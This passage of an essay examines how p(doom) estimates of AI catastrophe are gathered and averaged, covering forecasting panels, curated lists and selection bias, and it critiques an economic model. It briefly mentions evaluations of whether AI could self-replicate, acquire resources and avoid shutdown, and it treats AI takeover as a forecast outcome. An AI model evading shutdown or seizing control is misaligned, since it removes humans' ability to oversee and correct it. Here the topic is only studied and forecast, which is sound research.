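The concerned group's median fell, but the sceptics were responsible for little of the drop. Six concerned participants lowered their figures, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability to a kind of AI takeover that wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the definition used.

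The two groups agreed on more than the table shows. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. When the team extended the period to a thousand years and counted other severe harms, such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the medians were 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The groups differed far more over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

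"Sceptic" is also a slightly misleading name, because people who give a low p(doom) can still be concerned about the risk. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another wanted the same policy response whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

### LEAP, a panel that answers every month

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Each month the same panel receives a new set of questions, called a wave. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists and 60 superforecasters at launch. About 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

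The institute looked for prominent people, such as highly cited scientists and technical staff at the leading AI companies, whereas ESPAI counts anyone who published at the right venues. Policy specialists are the largest group of experts on the LEAP panel, so "the median expert" in its results isn't necessarily an AI researcher.

The mix of expert groups may matter little for forecasts of AI progress. The institute compared the groups in pairs and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Those comparisons were about how fast AI will advance, so the groups might still disagree about catastrophe.

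In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, the panel was asked about catastrophe, defined much as in the XPT as AI directly causing the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

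| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the LEAP experts' figure for 2100 is slightly lower than the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. This may be surprising, given how enormously AI advanced in between. The most likely explanation is that the XPT's AI experts had volunteered for a tournament about existential risk, while LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists who joined a panel about AI in general.

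Superforecasters don't always give lower estimates of AI risk than experts do. In the same wave, the panel estimated the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. People who doubt that AI will kill hundreds of millions can still think a smaller disaster is more likely than not.

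Without assuming either scenario, the median expert gave 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts these figures with a 25% chance of human extinction "within the next few decades", which it attributes to Dario Amodei. But Amodei's 25% was for a broader outcome than extinction and had no deadline. The panel and Amodei may well disagree, but this comparison makes the gap look much bigger than the evidence supports.

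The latest wave with published results seems to be Wave 10, from June and July 2026, which covered the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The panel thus associates rapid progress with both a higher risk of catastrophe and longer lives for those who avoid it, but a p(doom) figure covers only the risk.

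### A share of votes reported as a probability

The announcement of LEAP's first results incorrectly stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. According to the questionnaire in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts were not asked for the probability of each scenario. They had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

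No official statistic will show whether progress was "rapid", so the institute sensibly asked about the panel's votes, which it can count to score the forecasts. But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose a panellist sees a 10% chance that progress will be unmistakably rapid, in which case 90% of the panel would say so. Otherwise, the panellist expects 15% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, because people judge progress differently. The expected share is

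0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.225

or about 23%, more than twice the panellist's own probability. The two numbers would be sure to match only if the whole panel were going to agree. (These inputs are invented, and others would put the probability above the share.)

Readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, and by early December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The old wording remains in copies and summaries. Anyone who relied on it to treat 23% as the chance of the rapid scenario, and multiplied that by the risk within the scenario from Wave 9, would get a p(doom) that no panellist had given.

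A later question avoided this problem. In Wave 8, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts' median answer was 80%, which is a probability because the question asks about an event that will either happen or not.

### Whether track records favour either group

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 XPT questions settled by mid-2025. This is a partial check on whether superforecasters' lower p(doom) figures deserve more weight than experts' figures. Readers might reasonably give them more weight because superforecasters earned their name by forecasting accurately on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics.

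Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on at least one prominent question. They predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Todd (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a newer review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

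Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have, so a group's past errors are a poor guide to its current views. In LEAP's first wave and again nine months later, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters who answered both times moved from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them roughly halved. By then, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. For example, they thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts said 2030.

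Scoring forecasts early also puts people who expect slow progress at a disadvantage. A forecast that a milestone will take until 2035 is proved wrong as soon as the milestone is reached before then, but a forecast of 2027 can't be proved too optimistic until that year is over. The forecasts that have already failed are still wrong, but some that predict progress too soon may not have reached their deadlines. The results aren't independent either, because one unexpected burst of progress can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once.

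A forecaster who is right about AI progress can still be wrong about extinction, which also depends on whether AI systems will have dangerous goals, how well governments will respond and how hard it is to kill everyone. AI researchers should know more than superforecasters about the first, but not obviously about the other two. The speed of progress may also matter little to some people's estimates. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' median was 0.12%, even though they already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100. If all of the risk comes from such AI, becoming certain that it will arrive would raise a figure like that only to about 0.13%. An earlier arrival could add more by leaving more years for something to go wrong, but it would have to add a great deal to bring the sceptics near 20%.

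Forecasts about the danger itself would be better evidence, and the 22 participants spent much of their time looking for questions about it that would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would on average narrow the disagreement from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

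## What averaging a list gets wrong

Surveys and tournaments come with a mean and a median. Wikipedia's editors and PauseAI don't publish an average of their lists, but anyone can easily calculate one, and the result looks just like a survey finding. Showing the steps of the calculation makes clear how many decisions go into it.

### The average of Wikipedia's table

Only 16 of the 39 rows in Wikipedia's table of 5 December 2026 give a single number. Fourteen give a range and nine give a bound, such as "<1%" or ">90%", so an average needs rules for more than half of the rows. The simplest rules are to take the midpoint of a range and treat a bound as the figure itself, so that ">80%" becomes 80%. Hinton has two entries, and 10–20% is the one that takes other people's views into account. The average has to leave out Altman and Hassabis, because their entry, ">0%", gives no usable figure.

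The remaining 37 figures have a mean of 36% and a median of 20%, which is Bengio's figure. None of the figures is close to the mean, since 22 are 27.5% or lower and the other 15 are 50% or higher.

Other rules are about as defensible, and they give different answers.

| Rule | Rows | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints of ranges, bounds as stated | 37 | 36% | 20% |
| Low end of every range | 37 | 31% | 10% |
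| High end of every range | 37 | 41% | 25% |
| Hinton at 50%, his independent impression | 37 | 37% | 27.5% |
| Bounds moved halfway to 0% or 100% | 37 | 38% | 27.5% |
| Altman and Hassabis included at 0% | 39 | 34% | 17.5% |
| AI and AI safety researchers only | 17 | 59% | 75% |
| Everyone except those researchers | 20 | 17% | 10% |
| *2023 ESPAI, basic question* | *1,321* | *16%* | *5%* |
| *2023 ESPAI, within 100 years* | *655* | *14%* | *5%* |

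In ESPAI the median was the steadier of the two summaries, but here it is unstable because the list is short and has few people in the middle. Switching Hinton to his other figure raises it from 20% to 27.5%. Bengio's row would have had the same effect if it still gave the mistaken 50% from June 2025. Nobody on the list gave 27.5% as their estimate. It is the midpoint of 5–50%, the range listed for Aaronson, Legg and Shear.

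The mean is steadier, because changing one person's figure can move it by at most 2.7 points (100 divided by 37). Correcting two of the faulty entries hardly changes it. Removing Karnofsky, who was setting limits for other people's confidence, and entering Christiano at 22%, his figure for AI takeover, gives a mean of 35%.

Keeping only the 17 researchers makes by far the biggest difference, and it moves the list much further from ESPAI's survey of researchers. Most of the 17 work mainly on safety, so they are not typical of their field. Keeping only Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, whom PauseAI calls the three godfathers of AI, is also reasonable but has the opposite effect, giving a mean of 12%.

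### The gap between the list and the survey

Under the simplest rules, the list's mean is 20 points above the mean for ESPAI's basic question, and its median is four times as high. Selection bias may explain part of the gap, but the people on the list were also answering different questions at different times.

The dates probably explain little of the gap. Eleven of the 37 figures come from sources published in 2023, the year of the survey, and those 11 have a mean of 33% and a median of 20%. The group is small, but it suggests that the gap already existed that year.

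Researchers may have become more worried since then. Globaia cites a 2026 paper from AI Impacts on the December 2024 round of ESPAI, which covered 1,580 researchers, and reports that the median doubled to 10%. If both figures come from the same wording, the gap between the survey's median and the list's has shrunk from 15 points to 10. (In 2023 the question about losing control of AI already had a median of 10%, so the wording matters.)

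The effects of selection and wording are harder to separate, because that requires knowing how the listed people would answer ESPAI's question and how ordinary researchers would answer if an interviewer asked for their p(doom) without defining it. Both numbers are missing, so the table uses invented ones.

| Mean answer | ESPAI's question | An undefined p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Published researchers | 16% (survey) | 20% (invented) |
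| People on the list | 26% (invented) | 36% (list) |

If we start from the survey's 16% and change the question first and then the people, wording accounts for 4 points of the gap and selection for 16. If we change the people first, each accounts for 10 points. Both calculations are correct. They differ because, in this example, a vague question raises the listed people's answers more than it raises other researchers'. Even if we had all four numbers, one for each group on each question, there would be no single right way to divide the gap, and we have only two of them.

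Kestin and Soares faced the same problem with their Harvard audience. They list five likely reasons its estimates were higher than ESPAI's, including self-selection and the changes to the question, but don't estimate how much each contributed.

Publicity could matter too, since people may give a lower figure when their name is attached to it. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the write-up of the 2021 poll of safety researchers, considered whether this explained why the poll's figures were higher than public ones. The commenter doubted it because three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures than the poll. But those surveys had different respondents and somewhat different questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether publicity matters.

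Someone could easily fix part of this by emailing ESPAI's exact question to everyone on the list and publishing the answers. That would remove the differences in wording and give a much clearer measure of selection effects.

### Why more rows don't help

People who see a problem with a list of 37 figures often want to make it longer. The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out an exact formula that shows when this helps. For a group of N people, of whom n get counted,

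error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the mean opinion of the people counted minus the mean opinion of the whole group. The fraction counted is f = n/N, and σ is the standard deviation of opinions in the group, which measures how widely they vary. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether that person is counted. It is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if worried people are more likely to be counted.

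The formula is a rearrangement of the earlier one for selection, in which the error was a covariance divided by the average chance of being listed. If each person is assigned 1 if they are counted and 0 if they aren't, these numbers have an average of f and a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). Their covariance with opinion is therefore ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f gives Meng's result. The formula assumes nothing about how people came to be counted, so it holds for any sample, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out.

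Suppose there are 20,000 AI researchers, their p(doom) figures have a standard deviation of 25 points (it was 23 for ESPAI's basic question), and ρ is 0.03, a correlation too weak to notice in a chart. The last column shows how many randomly chosen researchers would give an equally accurate mean. The formula, n/(N − n) × 1/ρ², comes from *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023).

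| People counted | Fraction of the field | √((1 − f)/f) | Error | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.2% | 23.2 | 17 points | 2 |
| 2,778 | 14% | 2.5 | 2 points | 179 |

With these inputs, the 37 figures are worth about as much as asking two researchers picked out of a hat.

These numbers are only an illustration. More than half of the 37 people aren't AI researchers, so they don't belong to the group of 20,000, and nobody knows ρ. Statisticians can estimate ρ when they know the true average, as *Big data, big problems* (2021) explains. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) could do this because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had its own figures for how many people had been vaccinated. No such benchmark exists for researchers' opinions about doom. Treating ESPAI's mean as the true average and attributing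 the whole 20-point gap to selection would give a ρ of about 0.034, but that ignores the differences in wording and date. The 17-point error in the table therefore doesn't independently confirm that selection caused the gap.

Meng's formula also assumes that every recorded figure is correct, so it covers errors in who gets counted but not wrong figures in the list.

Making the list longer won't necessarily reduce the error. The table shows a much smaller error for 2,778 people, but it assumes that ρ stays at 0.03, which it usually won't as a list grows. Suppose Wikipedia's editors double the list and choose the new people in the same way as the old ones. Everyone's chance of having a row doubles, and worried people keep the same relative advantage. The square-root term falls by a factor of about 1.4, ρ rises by the same factor, and the error is still 17 points. If the list grew to 2,778 people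 with the same relative advantage, ρ would be about 0.28 and the error would still be 17 points.

A survey can do better because replying to an email depends much less on a person's opinion than getting into the news does. Random sampling is better still, because Meng shows that it keeps ρ at around 1/√N. For 20,000 people that is 0.007, so the average of 37 researchers chosen at random would typically be about 4 points from the true mean. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful from a well-stirred pot is enough whatever the pot's size.

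A longer list reliably produces false confidence, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Someone who treated the 37 figures as a random sample would report a mean of 36% with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. With four times as many rows of the same kind, the margin would be about half as wide, but the mean would be just as far off.

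His main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people who told pollsters that they would vote for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to be counted. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters are no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds the same problem in a poll for the 2024 election, where the states with bigger samples had bigger errors in Trump's share of the vote.

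### Surveys as single rows, and entries of zero

Some lists include survey results alongside individuals' figures, which makes their averages even harder to interpret. Adding ESPAI's 16.2% to Wikipedia's 37 figures as one more row lowers the mean from 36.2% to 35.7%. That row represents 1,321 researchers, but its effect of 0.5 points is smaller than the 0.9 points by which the live streamer Destiny's figure lowers the mean.

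Counting each respondent separately instead gives a mean of 16.7%, and the 37 named people barely affect it. This isn't obviously right either. It would give the 841 AI engineers on PauseAI's list 19 times the weight of the 44 safety researchers, although nobody had told the engineers what "doom" meant. For combining sources, Meng advises giving small, high-quality ones far more weight than their size suggests, but that still requires judging their quality.

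In PauseAI's group rows, the figures for engineers, safety researchers and machine learning researchers are means, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is a median. Averaging the whole page would combine these with individual opinions. It would also include the risk of dying from a gunshot wound, unless that row was removed first.

Entries of 0% cause a different problem, because a single one makes the geometric mean 0%. People often prefer the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n figures, for numbers that vary as widely as p(doom) figures, which range from tiny fractions of a percent to nearly 100%. The geometric mean of 0.01% and 1% is 0.1%, while the ordinary mean is about 0.5%, which the smaller figure barely affects.

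But multiplying anything by zero gives zero. Andreessen and Booch are both at 0%, so the geometric mean of Wikipedia's table is 0%, whatever the other 35 people think. Dropping both gives 19%, replacing their zeros with 0.01% gives 13%, and using one in a million gives 10%. Taking Booch's comparison with the oxygen in his room literally would again make the mean practically zero. At least one of the two was probably joking, yet the result depends mostly on what we decide they meant by "zero".

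Taking the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, has the same problem near both 0% and 100%. Yampolskiy's range runs from 99.9% to 99.999999%, or odds of 999 to 1 up to about 100 million to 1. Moving him from the bottom to the top of that range would raise the combined odds of the 35 nonzero rows by almost 40%, but would change the ordinary mean by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

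### PauseAI's figures in an economic model

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* is the most elaborate use of a curated list so far, and it avoids the worst mistake, because it never averages the figures. The model breaks p(doom) into four probabilities:

- p₁, that somebody builds transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people
- p₂, that this AI then takes over the important decisions
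- p₃, that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start
- p₄, that its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when they later turn out to be harmful

Doom can come from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner took nine figures from PauseAI's page, eight from individuals and one from the superforecasters, and chose values of p₁ to p₄ that roughly reproduce each one. For Bengio's 20% they set all four to 0.5, which gives 19%. For Amodei's 10–25% they made transformative AI certain, with a 30% chance of a takeover, and got 20%. They say that the four inputs are their own illustrations and that readers shouldn't attribute them to the people named.

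That warning is necessary because infinitely many combinations of the four numbers give a p(doom) of 20%, and they describe very different futures. In the Bengio scenario there is an even chance that nobody builds transformative AI, while in the Amodei scenario somebody certainly does. Growiec and Prettner point out that, for this reason, scenarios with the same p(doom) aren't equivalent.

The list's faults also carry over into the paper. The model's Hinton scenario uses 50%, apparently because PauseAI noted that he had said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes, although his all-things-considered estimate was 10–20%. LeCun's figure is "<0.01%" in the table of scenarios and "a confident 0%" in the text. The paper later describes experts' figures above 10% as covering the next 25–75 years. PauseAI warns on its page that people often leave out the time horizon, so Growiec and Prettner must have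 supplied that period themselves.

The paper's main result doesn't depend on the list, however. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. With fairly ordinary risk aversion, a discount rate of 3% a year and growth of 30% a year after an AI takeover, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and discussion both give 0.28%.) That limit is calculated from the planner's preferences and the growth rate, without using any p(doom) figure.

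Growiec and Prettner use the list only to compare the limit with what people believe, and the choice of average doesn't change the result of that comparison. The list's mean of 36%, its median of 20% and ESPAI's median of 5% are all far above the 0.28% limit, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is slightly above it.

Under other assumptions, the choice of mean could change the planner's decision. If the planner is less averse to risk (a coefficient of 1 instead of 1.5) and growth is 10% a year, the limit on acceptable risk rises to 19.5%. The planner would then build the AI based on ESPAI's mean of 16%, but not based on the list's mean, which is above the limit.

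Growiec and Prettner make their weakest use of the list when they estimate how much the planner would pay to remove the risk. They say that even LeCun's very low p(doom) would justify spending at least 10% of the world's consumption every year. Their calculation sets p₃ and p₄ to 1% each, which makes the chance of doom about 2%. But that is the chance of doom once AI has taken over. Their LeCun scenario gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance, which brings the overall risk down to 0.01%. The planner is therefore paying to avoid a risk about 200 times LeCun's.

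With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the paper's figures imply that the planner would give up 25% of consumption to avoid the 2% risk. Putting a 0.01% chance of immediate extinction into the same formula gives about 0.2%. That would still be well over $100 billion a year, compared with the roughly $50 million the paper cites for spending on catastrophic AI risks in 2020. So the claim about LeCun fails after the correction, but Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world spends too little still holds.

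Growiec and Prettner say that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts for p₁ to p₄. Asking them would be more useful than inferring these values from remarks on a campaign website. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* recommends wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It also criticizes people who study existential risk for often citing figures from badly done studies when better ones exist.

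### What a list can show

A curated list is good evidence for claims that need only a few examples. Hubinger's row is enough to refute the claim that nobody who builds advanced AI takes extinction seriously, and LeCun's row is enough to refute the claim that all the experts expect disaster. It doesn't matter how the editors found these people or whom they left out, as long as the two rows are accurate.

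Leaving people out of a list can make the range of opinion look narrower than it is, but never wider, because everyone on the list is a real person. Leaving people out could push an average either way. The figures at the ends of the range still need good sources. LeCun's is probably second-hand, but his opinion is certainly very far from Yampolskiy's.

Grey and Segerie set the figures from their list of named people beside one of ESPAI's means to show how much individuals vary. They conclude that the risk deserves serious attention because some knowledgeable people, including some who developed the technology, consider it substantial. A list can support that conclusion, which would hold even if the typical researcher's figure were 1%.

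Lists also show who gave each figure. Growiec and Prettner observe that the heads of several AI companies have mentioned risks of about 10–25% and continue to build the technology. An anonymous survey can't reveal a contradiction like that, because its answers aren't linked to names. For this purpose, it helps that the people on a list are famous, since Amodei's beliefs matter more to the rest of us than those of a randomly chosen author at a machine learning conference.

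### Better lists

Some people have built lists that avoid many of these faults. Aird (*Database of existential risk estimates*, 2020) announced a public spreadsheet of estimates of existential risks and similarly extreme outcomes, from AI and other causes. He linked first to a blank version so readers could record their own estimates before other people's figures influenced them.

Each estimate comes with a description of the outcome, which can be much more specific than "doom". *xrisk questions*, a file with entries copied from the database, includes a 50% estimate that humanity "avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential", which is different from a 50% chance of survival. For another entry, a 0.2% risk, keeping only the percentage would omit a note that the people who reported the estimate seem to treat it as a figure for extinction, although the quotation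 suggests a global catastrophe.

Aird also asked readers to point out estimates that he had misinterpreted or that needed more context, and promised to check the comments regularly. Wikipedia's readers can correct errors too, but Aird specifically asked about misinterpretation, the mistake that causes the most trouble.

Globaia's chart of p(doom) figures is the best designed of those described so far. It puts surveys and individuals in separate bands, which helps keep readers from counting a thousand researchers as one person. A third band quotes people who have spoken about the danger without giving a number. Altman and Hassabis would belong there, since ">0%" leaves out the little they did say. Readers can hover over any entry to see the wording, the date and the source.

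Globaia removed any figure it couldn't trace to the person's own words, so some prominent people have no dot on its chart. A dashed arrow marks a revised estimate, and a hollow marker shows a second figure from the same source. With rules like these, a list could show both of Hinton's numbers, and nobody would have to choose between them.

Even so, Globaia's editors chose the people, and good labels can't correct for that. A list-maker could do so only by setting a rule for choosing names in advance, such as the senior author of each of last year's 200 most cited AI papers. They would also have to ask everyone the same question and report how many didn't reply. This would be a small survey, though it could still print the names of everyone who agreed to be named.
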